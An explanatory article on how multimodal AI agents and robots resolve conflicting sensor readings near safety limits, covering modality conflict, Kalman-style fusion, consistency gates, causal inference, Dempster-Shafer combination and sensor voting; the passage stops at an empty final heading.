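# How multimodal AI agents handle conflicting evidence about safety limits

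## What it means for sensors to disagree about a safety limit

A multimodal AI agent chooses actions based on several kinds of input, such as camera images, laser ranges, touch, sound or text. Engineers give an agent several inputs because each one fails in different circumstances, but the inputs sometimes contradict each other. These contradictions matter most near a limit that the agent must not cross. Suppose a mobile robot moving towards an obstacle must stop if its clearance, the distance it has left, falls below 1.0 m. Its range sensor reads 0.8 m, but software estimates a larger clearance from the camera image. If that estimate is above 1.0 m, the robot should stop according to the range sensor but can continue according to the camera. It will do one or the other even if nobody designed a way to resolve the conflict.

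Each kind of input is a modality, or channel. A safety limit is a condition the agent must not violate, such as a minimum distance, a maximum force or a closed area, and clearance is the distance from the agent to the nearest such limit. For the robot, the limit is the face of the obstacle, and the 1.0 m rule keeps a margin in front of it. Commercial robots work under similar rules. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of its July 2026 robot models, describes a model that stops a robot safely if someone comes too close. Clearance can also guide path planning. The navigation model in *Multimodal embodiment-aware navigation transformer* (2026), which uses a camera and lidar (laser ranging), generates several paths and discards those that leave too little room for a robot of the given size.

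Two readings can differ without conflicting. If a range sensor measures the distance to the same wall many times, its readings scatter. The standard deviation is the typical size of that scatter. If the errors follow the usual bell curve around the true distance, about two readings in three fall within one standard deviation of it and about 95 in 100 within two. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so a sensor with a standard deviation of 0.1 m has a variance of 0.01 m². Reliability is one divided by the variance, so halving the standard deviation makes a sensor four times as reliable. If two sensors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m read 0.80 m and 0.84 m, the difference is ordinary scatter, and it is natural to combine the readings into one estimate, which engineers call fusion. A consistency gate tests whether two readings differ by more than their stated errors can explain.

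Modality conflict occurs when two channels support incompatible answers to the same question about the world. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines it as Info(V) ≠ Info(T), for an image V and a text T. Taken literally, that covers almost any picture and caption, since no caption holds everything in a picture. The paper's three specific cases are more useful. The text may mention an object that the image lacks, give an object a different attribute (a red apple in the text, a green one in the image), or place two objects differently (a cat on the table in the text, on the floor in the image). *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines conflict more precisely, as two sources supporting factual statements that cannot both be true.

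A missing channel, which gives no readings, and a degraded channel, whose readings have lost precision, are not in themselves conflicts. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026) reports a trial in which a fog-filled room left a robot's lidar with almost no returns and blinded its camera completely, while the radar kept working and no other sensor contradicted it. Degradation can lead to conflict, though. If a camera with a dirty lens keeps reporting its usual margin of error, it overstates its precision, and its readings will eventually contradict the lidar's. Sensors can also agree and be wrong in a common-cause failure, where one fault corrupts several channels at once. For example, if a faulty clock stamps old readings as current while a robot approaches an obstacle, the range sensor and the camera both show where the robot was a moment ago, and both overstate the clearance.

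### Four kinds of conflict

In the robot's case, one physical sensor disagrees with another. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same street scenes and recorded which detectors found each real object. In the validation part of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, both detectors found 37.8% of 187,544 objects, the camera alone 8.6%, the lidar alone 22.4%, and neither 31.2%. Within 10 m of the car, exactly one detector found 23.9% of objects. These figures are at best a rough guide to how often sensors conflict on the road. A detector that detected an object but placed it badly counts as having missed it, a different pair of detectors would give different numbers, and the count covers only real objects, so it leaves out false alarms.

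False alarms can be just as hard to handle. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) describes a robot with a thermal camera and a colour camera that is told to touch a box in front of a mirror. Its training included scenes with two real boxes but none with a mirror, so the reflection looks like a legitimate target. A safety filter, a separate layer that changes or blocks actions predicted to cross a safety limit, stops any movement that would hit the wall. The paper counts a blocked movement as a failed trial, which seems right because the filter prevents the collision without establishing which box is real.

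A sensor can also contradict a written or spoken claim, as when a warehouse worker tells the robot that the aisle is clear while the range sensor reads 0.8 m. Most experiments on language-based models use a milder version of this conflict. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) gives the example of asking what colour the sky is when a passage describes it as overcast and grey but a photograph shows it clear and blue. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the signs in a street photograph so that the writing points to one part of the world and the buildings and roads to another. Both the words and the surroundings then come through the camera, so a camera fault would affect both sides of the conflict.

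A third kind of conflict is between a sensor and a stored map. For example, the map may show an open corridor where the lidar detects a barrier that builders put up that morning. Trusting the newer reading is often sensible, but the same disagreement can arise when the map and the lidar are both accurate and the robot has misjudged its position on the map. A map can also include limits that no sensor could detect, such as a forbidden zone that is unmarked on the floor.

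Finally, a sensor reading can contradict what a model learned in training. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes knowledge conflict more broadly as a tension between outside evidence and parametric memory, which is what training has stored in the model's weights. A model trained on thousands of pictures of shops may predict that the floor continues behind the counter, where a depth camera shows a stairwell. Tang and colleagues count these learned expectations as a source of knowledge alongside vision and text. They are not strictly a channel, because they don't arrive through a sensor. A recording of the robot's inputs won't contain them, so an investigator who compares those inputs after an accident may find no conflict.

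### Why a claim differs from a measurement

The worker's remark that the aisle is clear cannot be combined with the 0.8 m in a formula. JCGM's *measurement result*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), describes a result as generally a value with an uncertainty, though the value may stand alone if the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose. An annotation to the entry cites an older guide's stricter wording, under which an estimate is complete only with a statement of its uncertainty. The worker's remark doesn't include an uncertainty, a time of observation, or what "clear" means for a robot of this width.

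Text may also give an order. "The aisle is clear, go ahead" contains both a claim about the world and an instruction, and the two need different treatment. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. The company's own rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's, while instructions in quoted text, images and the outputs of software tools have no authority by default. This ranking does not determine how much to believe each source. A photographed sign reading "lane closed" has no authority over the model under these rules, but it is good evidence that the lane is closed. Similarly, a user's right to direct the robot does not make the user's estimate of the clearance more precise.

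### Three outcomes, and how to tell them apart

Modality following means giving the answer that one of the conflicting channels supports. The robot stops because it relies on the range sensor, or drives on because it relies on the camera. An engineer may have designed it to do this, for example by having it use the shorter of the two distances.

False agreement is an answer that treats conflicting channels as consistent or invents a detail to reconcile them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a dog surfing, with no ball in it, paired with the question of what colour the ball is. A model that answers "green" has accepted that there is a ball and made up a colour that came from neither the picture nor the question. Similarly, the robot might report that both sensors show adequate clearance, or invent a low cable that only the range sensor can detect. Averaging two readings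 that cannot both be right is also false agreement, because neither sensor supports the resulting distance.

An agent flags a conflict when it says that the channels disagree, or when it abstains, stops or asks a question because they do. In the surfing dog example, Zhang and colleagues want the model to reply that the image contains no ball. The drawback of flagging is that the next part of the system still needs an answer. In a driving example from *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026), a language model that received contradictory reports about the type of vehicle ahead tended to stay uncertain or hedge, which the paper treats as a weakness for later decisions. The paper's own system merges the reports into a single record for the vehicle and marks the resolved conflict in a field, so that an engineer can still find the disagreement. A conflict may also have no visible effect. Tang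 and colleagues distinguish an objective conflict, which exists in the input and the model's trained expectations, from an effective one, which the model encounters while reasoning.

One correct answer is poor evidence that an agent handles conflicting sensors well. A robot that always relies on its range sensor will stop correctly at 0.8 m, but it will drive into a glass door when the laser passes through the glass and only the camera detects the handle. A robot that chooses a channel at random will be right about half the time. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that a good score on tests where sign and scene agree is no direct evidence that a model can choose well when they conflict. They therefore show each model five versions of every scene: the original, one without the selected writing, one with other writing that suits the place, one with unrelated writing, and one whose writing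 points somewhere else. Comparing the version without the selected writing to the misleading version separates the harm done by a false sign from the harm of losing the true one.

Barua and colleagues also vary the quality of the evidence. They blur the image and replace words in the passage, each independently in six steps, which gives 36 conditions for every question. The method, which psychologists call cue conflict, comes from experiments on human perception. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) also apply it to robot policies.

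Such experiments use log-odds to measure how strongly a model leans towards one of two answers. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Even chances give 0, nine to one in favour of the first answer gives about 2.2, and nine to one against it gives about −2.2. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. Barua and colleagues divide the probability of the text's answer by that of the other answer, so a positive number means the model prefers the text's answer.

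Integration bias means giving a channel more or less weight than the strength of its evidence warrants. A model that favors the text isn't necessarily biased towards it, because the passage may have been clear and the photograph blurred, in which case a fair observer would also go with the passage. To measure the bias, Barua and colleagues first record how far the passage alone and the image alone move the model's log-odds, then estimate how much weight each of those shifts gets when both are present. The bias is the ratio of the two weights.

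### How several channels enter one model

Most of these experiments use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. Inside a VLM, an encoder, a neural network specialised for one kind of input, typically cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Text goes through a similar step. The resulting units, called tokens, each represent an image patch, a word or part of a word. At every layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much weight each token should give the others, then updates the token with a weighted blend of their contents. After many layers, the model's representation of the word "clear" may depend heavily on the image, or hardly at all. Training shapes these weights to improve the model's predictions, but doesn't require them to match how reliable each channel is.

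A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images, an instruction and often the robot's own state, and produces robot movements. According to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the state can include the position, speed and torque of each joint, the pose of the hand, and the opening and force of the gripper. Some VLAs divide each movement into numbered steps and select among them the way a language model selects words, while others generate a smooth trajectory directly.

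Designers disagree about where a model should receive the robot's state. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that writes the state as text tokens, another that inserts it as numerical vectors into the language model's sequence, and a third that sends it directly to the module that generates movements. In the paper's experiments, the state consists of 16 numbers that cover the position and orientation of the hand and base, plus two gripper joints, and it includes no error estimate.

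Some robots run both types of model. In the system that Parada describes, a VLM reasons about the task and tracks its progress while a VLA handles motor control, so the two could resolve the same conflict differently, and the robot's movement might not match its plan. A safety filter may also depend on such a model. The filter in *VLSA* (2025) uses a VLM to identify the single most critical obstacle, then uses depth data to locate it, so it will guard against the wrong object if the VLM makes a mistake.

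A conventional driving system keeps an explicit track for each object around the car, with an estimated position and velocity and a variance for each, and updates it with every new reading. An engineer can look up how far the lidar and camera differ on a particular cyclist and write a rule for that situation. *Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception for Efficient and Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes mobile-robot software with such a rule. The software identifies possible moving obstacles from the shape of the lidar points, projects the points into the camera image, and keeps a candidate only if enough of the points around it fall inside the outline of something an image model has recognised as movable.

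The contrast is less clear than it used to be, because many driving detectors now combine camera and lidar inside a neural network. Cao and colleagues object that nobody can query the weights of such a detector before it goes on the road. When the software keeps a variance for each reading, a person can calculate by hand what the robot should conclude from its 0.8 m reading and the camera's larger one.

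## Combining readings that differ slightly

Suppose the software in the robot example estimates a clearance of 1.6 m from the camera image, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, while the range sensor reads 0.8 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Errors of this size could produce the 0.8 m gap by chance. If they did, both readings carry information about the same distance, and the robot gets a better estimate by combining them than by picking one.

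### The weighting formula

The simplest way to combine two readings is a weighted average. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, derive the best weights in a few lines. Let x₁ be the camera's reading and x₂ the range sensor's, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The weights must add up to one, because two identical readings should give back the same value. If w is the range sensor's weight, the fused estimate is

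y = (1 − w)x₁ + w x₂

and, as long as the two errors are unrelated, its variance is

σ² = (1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂²

The best w makes this variance as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(1 − w)σ₁² + 2wσ₂² = 0, and therefore

w = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. Dividing top and bottom by σ₁²σ₂² gives w = (1/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), which is the range sensor's share of the total reliability. Putting w back into the variance gives σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), so the reliability of the fused estimate is the sum of the two reliabilities.

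| | Reading (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Variance (m²) | Reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 6.25 | 0.2 |
| Range sensor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Fused | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.032 | 31.25 | |

A plain average of the two readings would be 1.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.22 m, which is less precise than the range sensor alone. So the camera improves the estimate only if its weight is low enough, and then only modestly. *Do we always need a filter?* (2014) considers two sources with the same four-to-one variance ratio and finds the fused estimate closer to the truth than the less precise source roughly three times in four. In a similar calculation for the robot, the fused estimate is closer to the truth than the range reading only about 58% of the time.

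### What the formula assumes

Both sensors must be unbiased, meaning that each one's errors average out to zero. A camera that always reads 0.5 m too long would make the fused estimate 0.1 m too long, and taking more readings wouldn't remove the error.

The errors must also be uncorrelated, so that the camera reading long gives no clue about whether the range sensor does too. Independent errors always meet this condition. *The Subjective Visual Vertical and the Subjective Haptic Vertical*, a study of how people judge which way is up, stresses that combining two estimates this way is optimal only if their noise is uncorrelated. If the robot's two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the camera is zero. The weights in the table would then produce an estimate whose true standard deviation is 0.21 m, slightly worse than the range sensor alone, while the formula still gives 0.18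 m.

The standard deviations also have to be right, and they change. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* points out that people would have to adjust the weights of sight and touch from moment to moment, because the precision of each depends on the viewing conditions and the object. A robot's camera likewise becomes less precise in poor light, so the standard deviation assigned to its readings has to increase.

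The weights do not depend on the errors following a bell curve. Pei and colleagues call it a common misconception that they do, since the derivation uses only variances. The bell curve matters when the robot needs a probability. If the errors are independent and normal, the likelihood of a true clearance d is proportional to

exp[−(x₁ − d)²/2σ₁² − (x₂ − d)²/2σ₂²]

This is a bell curve in d, centred on the fused estimate and with the fused variance. Reading it as a probability distribution for d also requires assuming that the robot considered all distances equally likely before the readings arrived. The 1.0 m limit is 0.04 m, or 0.22 standard deviations, above the fused estimate, so on those assumptions the probability that the robot is inside the limit is about 0.59.

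### From an estimate to a decision to stop

The robot needs more than the fused estimate to decide whether to stop, because one of the two possible mistakes is much more serious than the other. If it only compared the estimate with the 1.0 m limit, it would stop at 0.96 m. But if the camera had read 1.9 m, the estimate would have been 1.02 m, and the robot would have driven on with a 46% chance of being inside the limit.

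The standard rule, which Elkan (2001) sets out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if it suits the less likely state of the world. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment although the payment is probably legitimate. For the robot, let p be the probability that it is inside the limit, C the cost of a collision and S the cost of a needless stop. For simplicity, suppose that driving on inside the limit always ends in a collision. The expected cost of driving on is then pC and that of stopping is (1 − p)S. The robot should stop if pC > (1 − p)S, which rearranges to

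p > S / (S + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If a collision costs 100 times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines, and the robot's costs are open to that objection because a stop takes time even when it is necessary. If every stop costs S, the condition for stopping becomes pC > S and the threshold becomes exactly 1%. This correction is trivial at a ratio of 100 to 1, but at 2 to 1 it would raise the threshold from a third to a half.

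At 0.59 the robot should clearly stop. It should also stop on the camera's evidence alone, because a reading of 1.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.4 m leaves a 6.7% chance that the true clearance is below 1.0 m, which is several times the threshold. The two sensors' readings fall on opposite sides of the limit, but at these costs both support stopping. The camera reading alone would justify driving on only if a collision cost less than about 14 times as much as a needless stop.

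The rule can also be stated as a minimum distance. With a standard deviation of 0.18 m, the fused estimate must be at least 1.42 m for the probability of being inside the limit to fall below the threshold. With the range sensor alone, the minimum would be 1.47 m. Adding the camera therefore lets the robot go about 5 cm closer at the same risk.

These distances depend heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, because a 1% threshold concerns rare errors, where the curve's shape is hardest to check. If an engineer knows the variance but not the shape, Cantelli's inequality, a general bound, requires the estimate to be ten standard deviations beyond the limit, or about 1.8 m instead of 0.42 m. The cost ratio is also uncertain, because entering the 1.0 m margin isn't yet a collision. If one entry in ten led to a collision, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

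### The experiments on people

The idea of testing a perceiver against this formula comes from research on human senses. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked four people to judge the height of a ridge, about 55 mm tall, which they saw on a display and felt between finger and thumb through force-feedback devices. The experimenters first tested each sense alone. People could reliably detect a height difference of about 8.5% by touch and about 4% by sight with a clean image, but the threshold for sight rose to 20% as the experimenters added noise. From these thresholds, the formula predicts a weight for vision of about 0.8 with the clean image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

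Next, Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights of a ridge differ by up to 6 mm, and asked people to compare it with a ridge whose seen and felt heights agreed. The height at which the two ridges seemed equal showed how much weight people gave each sense. These weights were close to the predictions, and so was the gain in precision from using both senses. None of the four participants had noticed the conflict. The noise level changed at random between trials, so people must have set their weights within the one second that each ridge was present.

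*The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration* (Alais and Burr, 2004) applied the same test to sight and sound. People usually hear a ventriloquist's voice coming from the puppet, and the traditional explanation was that vision captured sound. Alais and Burr had people locate blurred blobs of light and brief clicks. The typical error was about 1° for the smallest blob, 20° for the largest and 6° for the click. When the experimenters moved the blob up to 5° one way and the click the same distance the other way, people placed the event near the blob if it was small, near the click if the blob was large, and about halfway between if the blob was medium-sized. For two equally precise senses, the formula predicts that combining them shrinks the error by a factor of √2, or 1.414, and the average over six people was 1.425.

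In the earlier *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization* (2003), Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin had ten people locate an event whose image and sound were 3° apart, with five levels of visual noise. As the noise increased, the weight for vision fell from about 0.8 to about 0.5, but it was consistently higher than the formula predicted. Battaglia and colleagues could match the data by adding a built-in expectation that vision is precise. Alais and Burr suggested instead that the results might differ because their own participants had trained extensively on sounds, or because the image in the earlier experiment was always to the left of the sound, which might have led people to adapt.

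A larger replication supports Battaglia and colleagues on the weights. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, preregistered their methods and tested 36 people, adjusting the blob's size until each person located it about as precisely as the sound. Precision improved as the formula predicts, but people gave vision too much weight, and the excess was statistically significant in 20 of the 36 individually. The excess also appeared among the 23 people who reported no conflict. Meijer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people are never quite sure that the sight and the sound come from one source. That fits the finding of Roach, Heron and McGraw (2006), in *Resolving multisensory conflict*, that people gradually stop combining sight and sound as the discrepancy grows.

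People can use the wrong weights and still get nearly the best possible precision, because the variance changes very little near its minimum. The same is true of the robot. If it gave the camera a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the standard deviation would rise only from 0.179 m to 0.184 m, which an engineer might never notice in a test of average accuracy. But the fused estimate would move from 0.96 m to 1.04 m, crossing the limit.

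The formula holds up well in some settings. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) studied people holding a disk by its edge. A person can judge the disk's size from the distance between their fingers and from how its curve dents the skin. The researchers concluded that people combine the two cues optimally.

### Repeating the calculation over time

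A moving robot gets new readings many times a second and has a rough estimate of how far it has moved since the last one. A Kalman filter, which Kalman (1960) introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, combines the two. It alternates between predicting the present state from the previous estimate and correcting that prediction with a new reading. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, illustrates prediction with an aeroplane that was in Shanghai an hour ago and has been heading west, so it must now be somewhere around Wuhan.

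The correction uses the same weighting as before, with the prediction in place of one sensor. Pei and colleagues write it as

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

where K, the Kalman gain, is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Suppose the robot rolls another 0.1 m towards the obstacle while braking. Its prediction is now 0.86 m. Wheel slip makes the movement uncertain, which might raise the variance from 0.032 to 0.040 m². If the range sensor, whose variance is also 0.040 m², now reads 0.80 m, K is 0.5. The new estimate is 0.83 m and its standard deviation is 0.14 m. The robot can then discard the old readings, because Pei and colleagues show that fusing estimates one at a time gives the same result as fusing them all at once. Filters on real robots usually track several quantities together, with matrices in place of single variances, so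 that a reading of position can also correct the estimated speed.

Neither the weights nor the fused variance depends on the readings. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* derives the filter's coefficients from an equation for the estimate's expected error, and for a simple linear system an engineer can solve that equation before the robot moves. Pei and colleagues note that their proof doesn't require the two sources to have the same mean, so the formula gives an answer even when the sensors are measuring different things. If the camera in the original example had read 0.8 m, matching the range sensor, the fused standard deviation would still have been 0.18 m. Suppose instead that the camera software misses the obstacle and reports the clearance to a wall 4.0 m away. The fused estimate becomes 1.44 m, a distance that neither reading supports, and its standard deviation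 is again 0.18 m. The calculated probability of being inside the limit is 0.7%, which is below the threshold for stopping, so the robot drives on. Using the range sensor alone, that probability would be 84%.

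## Deciding whether two readings can both be right

Suppose the camera reads 3.0 m instead of 1.6 m, with the same standard deviation of 0.4 m, while the range sensor still reads 0.8 m. Weighting the readings by reliability gives a clearance of 1.24 m and a 9% probability that the robot is inside the 1.0 m limit, compared with 84% from the range sensor alone. The robot would still stop, because 9% is above the 1% threshold.

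The result is much worse if the camera's stated error is wrong. Suppose an engineer measured it in good light and entered a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The camera now gets four fifths of the weight, and the fused estimate becomes 2.56 m with a standard deviation of 0.09 m. The limit is 17 standard deviations away, so the estimate no longer indicates any danger, although the obstacle hasn't moved and the range sensor still reads 0.8 m.

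### The consistency gate

A weighted average makes sense only if both sensors are measuring the same distance with roughly the errors they state. A consistency gate tests this before the robot combines anything. If the errors are independent, the difference between the readings has a variance of σ₁² + σ₂², so the gate computes

D = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

When both sensors work as stated and their errors follow a bell curve, D has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and stays below 3.84 in 95% of comparisons. For the camera reading of 1.6 m, D is 0.64/0.20 = 3.2, so the readings pass. For a reading of 3.0 m, D is 4.84/0.20, or about 24. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million comparisons.

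The gate is good at catching an overconfident sensor. With the camera's standard deviation wrongly set to 0.1 m, D rises to 97. The gate can miss the opposite mistake, because a stated standard deviation of 1.2 m would lower D to 3.3. But the camera would then have less than 3% of the weight and could shift the combined estimate only slightly.

A 95% threshold also rejects 5% of comparisons between healthy sensors. A robot that compares readings ten times a second would detect a false conflict about every two seconds, so engineers often use a stricter threshold or wait for repeated failures. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a fault detector that monitors how fast robots advance through their tasks and smooths its alarms over time. It checks separately for stalled signals because they can pass the chi-square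 test.

D is the same whichever reading is wrong, so it can't identify the faulty one. A Kalman filter seems to avoid this problem by comparing each new reading with the filter's prediction and treating any mismatch as an error in the reading. *NDKF* (2025), a Kalman filter spread over several sensor nodes, either skips a reading that fails the test or multiplies its stated variance. If the robot multiplied the camera's variance by ten, the fused estimate would fall from 1.24 m to 0.85 m.

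That works only if the prediction is right. Suppose the robot has been relying on its camera for several seconds and predicts a clearance of 3.0 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. When the range sensor then reads 0.8 m, D is 37 and the filter discards the correct reading. It may keep doing so as long as the camera readings support the prediction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version, the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone moves a robot without its software registering the move, and the software has to recover from a grossly wrong estimate of the robot's location. A particle filter, which keeps many weighted estimates, can represent two widely separated possibilities at once, unlike a filter that uses a single bell curve. With a particle filter, the robot could keep both 0.8 m and 3.0 m as candidates and stop if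 the nearer one is likely enough.

Gating also distorts the records that engineers use to check the stated errors. For healthy sensors D should average 1, but if the gate removes everything above 3.84, the remaining values average about 0.76. An engineer who looked only at accepted readings might conclude that the sensors are more precise than stated and reduce the variances, which would make the gate reject even more good readings. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns that the usual consistency check isn't valid for accepted readings unless the engineer corrects for the gate.

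### The probability of a shared source

A gate gives a yes or no answer, so a tiny change in one reading can switch the robot from combining the two to treating them as incompatible. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, instead calculate the probability that two signals come from one source. If p is the probability of a common source before the signals arrive, Bayes' rule gives

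P(one source | x₁, x₂) = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂)

where L₁ is the likelihood of getting these two readings from one source and L₂ the likelihood of getting them from two. The model calculates the best estimate under each hypothesis and then averages the two estimates, weighting each by its probability.

For the robot, suppose the two sensors detect the same object 90% of the time, and any distance up to 10 m is equally likely in advance. If the camera reads 1.6 m, the probability that both sensors detected the same object is 94%, and the estimated distance to the range sensor's object is 0.95 m, close to the ordinary fused value. If the camera reads 3.0 m, that probability is below 0.05% and the estimate is 0.80 m. Between these two readings, the estimate rises slightly and then falls. No camera reading beyond 0.8 m can move the estimate past 0.98 m, whereas the weighted average has no such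 limit.

The model also returns a separate estimate of 3.0 m for the camera's object. Both objects may be real, for example a glass panel with a wall behind it, and the robot must then keep a safe distance from the nearer one. But the model attributes each signal to something in the world, so an engineer would have to add a hypothesis for a broken sensor.

Körding and colleagues developed the model to explain human perception. Nineteen people saw a brief pattern, heard a burst of noise, or both, at any of five positions 5° apart, and reported where each one was. With four adjustable numbers, the model explained 97% of the variance in their responses, compared with 56% for the traditional model, which always fuses the signals. The best-fitting value of p was 0.28, which seems reasonable because the sight and sound came from the same position in only five of the 25 pairings.

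The model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people said whether a light and a sound had one cause. When they reported two causes, they placed the sound farther from the light than it was. Körding and colleagues attribute this to selection, because people tend to report two causes on trials where noise in their hearing made the sound seem farther from the light. A gate selects in a similar way, keeping only the readings whose errors happened to be small.

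### Errors with an unknown connection

All of these calculations treat the two sensors' errors as independent, but often nobody knows whether they are. The camera software and the range tracker might both use the same estimate of the robot's speed. Even within one sensor, neighbouring laser beams can have related errors if they hit the same object, as Gammelli and colleagues note.

Covariance intersection is a way to combine estimates without knowing how their errors are related. For a single distance, with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, it sets the combined reliability to

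r = ωr₁ + (1 − ω)r₂

where ω is between 0 and 1. Ordinary fusion adds the two reliabilities, while this averages them, so the result is never more precise than the better sensor. If two estimates each have a variance of 1, assuming independence would reduce the variance to 0.5. In the same example in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

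The method is more useful when the quantity has several dimensions. Suppose one sensor locates an obstacle with a variance of 0.01 m² sideways and 0.04 m² in depth, and another has the reverse. With ω at 0.5, the combined variance is 0.016 m² in both directions, so each sensor compensates for the other's less accurate direction. If the errors were known to be independent, the combined variance would be 0.008 m². Li describes this pessimism as the method's drawback, because the method can't use any independent information in the sources. Ajgl and Straka (2024) write in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* that methods for completely unknown correlation are mature, but that partially known correlation is still an active research area.

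*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that the guarantee against overconfidence holds only if each input's stated error is at least as large as its real one. The miscalibrated camera doesn't meet this condition. If the robot chooses ω to minimise the variance, it will put all the weight on the camera, whose stated standard deviation is 0.1 m, and conclude that the clearance is 3.0 m. That is even further from the range reading than the 2.56 m from ordinary fusion. Covariance intersection protects against a hidden connection between errors, but an engineer still needs a gate to catch a wrong reading.

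### Combining beliefs instead of distances

Some detectors report categories, such as "wall" or "clear floor", with a degree of confidence. Dempster-Shafer theory divides each source's belief, which totals 1, among sets of possibilities. For a camera facing glare, an engineer might assign 0.6 to "clear" and leave the other 0.4 uncommitted by assigning it to "clear or blocked". Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each belief from one by each belief from the other and assigning the product to the possibilities that both sets include. If the sets share no possibilities, the beliefs conflict, and the rule discards their product. It then scales up the remaining products so that they add up to 1.

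In Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample to Dempster's rule, one doctor assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumour, while another assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their values for it gives 0.01. The rule discards the remaining 0.99 as conflict and rescales the tumour's value to 0.01/0.01 = 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors considered it unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million. A robot could similarly become certain of a glass door because one detector favoured a wall, another favoured clear floor, and both gave glass a small chance.

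One defence of the rule is that its result follows correctly from bad inputs. Each doctor gave the other's preferred diagnosis a belief of exactly zero, so if both are right, the tumour is the only possible diagnosis. The usual remedy is to discount the sources. If each doctor is considered 90% reliable and the rest of the belief goes to "any of the three", the rule gives 41% each to meningitis and concussion and 13% to the tumour, with 5% uncommitted, which seems far more sensible. Others recommend checking how much the sources conflict before using the result.

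*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that the two sources may be equally reliable, and that no theory determines in advance how much conflict is too much. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival way of redistributing the conflict, also rejects a reply by Rolf Haenni. Haenni allowed a patient to have more than one of the conditions, but Zadeh's diagnoses excluded each other, so *DSmT* concludes that Haenni solved a different problem.

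Philippe Smets proposed leaving the conflict in the result. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this as an open-world assumption, under which the true answer may be missing from the list. This is useful for a robot near a limit because a conflict of 0.99 is a strong reason to stop, and Dempster's rule deletes it in the final step.

### Voting

A simpler approach is to have each sensor produce an alarm or no alarm, and count the alarms. Suppose a robot has three sensors with independent errors. Each gives a false alarm in 1% of checks when the path is clear, and misses an obstacle in 5% of checks when one is present.

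| Rule for stopping | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 5% |
| Any of three | 3.0% | 0.0125% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

If the robot stops on any alarm, it misses an obstacle only when all three sensors do, which has a probability of 0.05³. Majority voting misses an obstacle when at least two sensors do, which is 58 times as likely, but it produces only a hundredth as many false alarms. If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, majority voting is better unless an obstacle is present in more than about 4% of checks.

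These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared fault, such as a power dip, that disables all three. Each sensor still misses 5% of obstacles, so testing them individually would reveal no change. But the miss rate for stopping on any alarm rises to 0.51%, about 40 times as high as before, and the rate for majority voting rises to 1.1%. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor would barely help if the same fault disabled it too.

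### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

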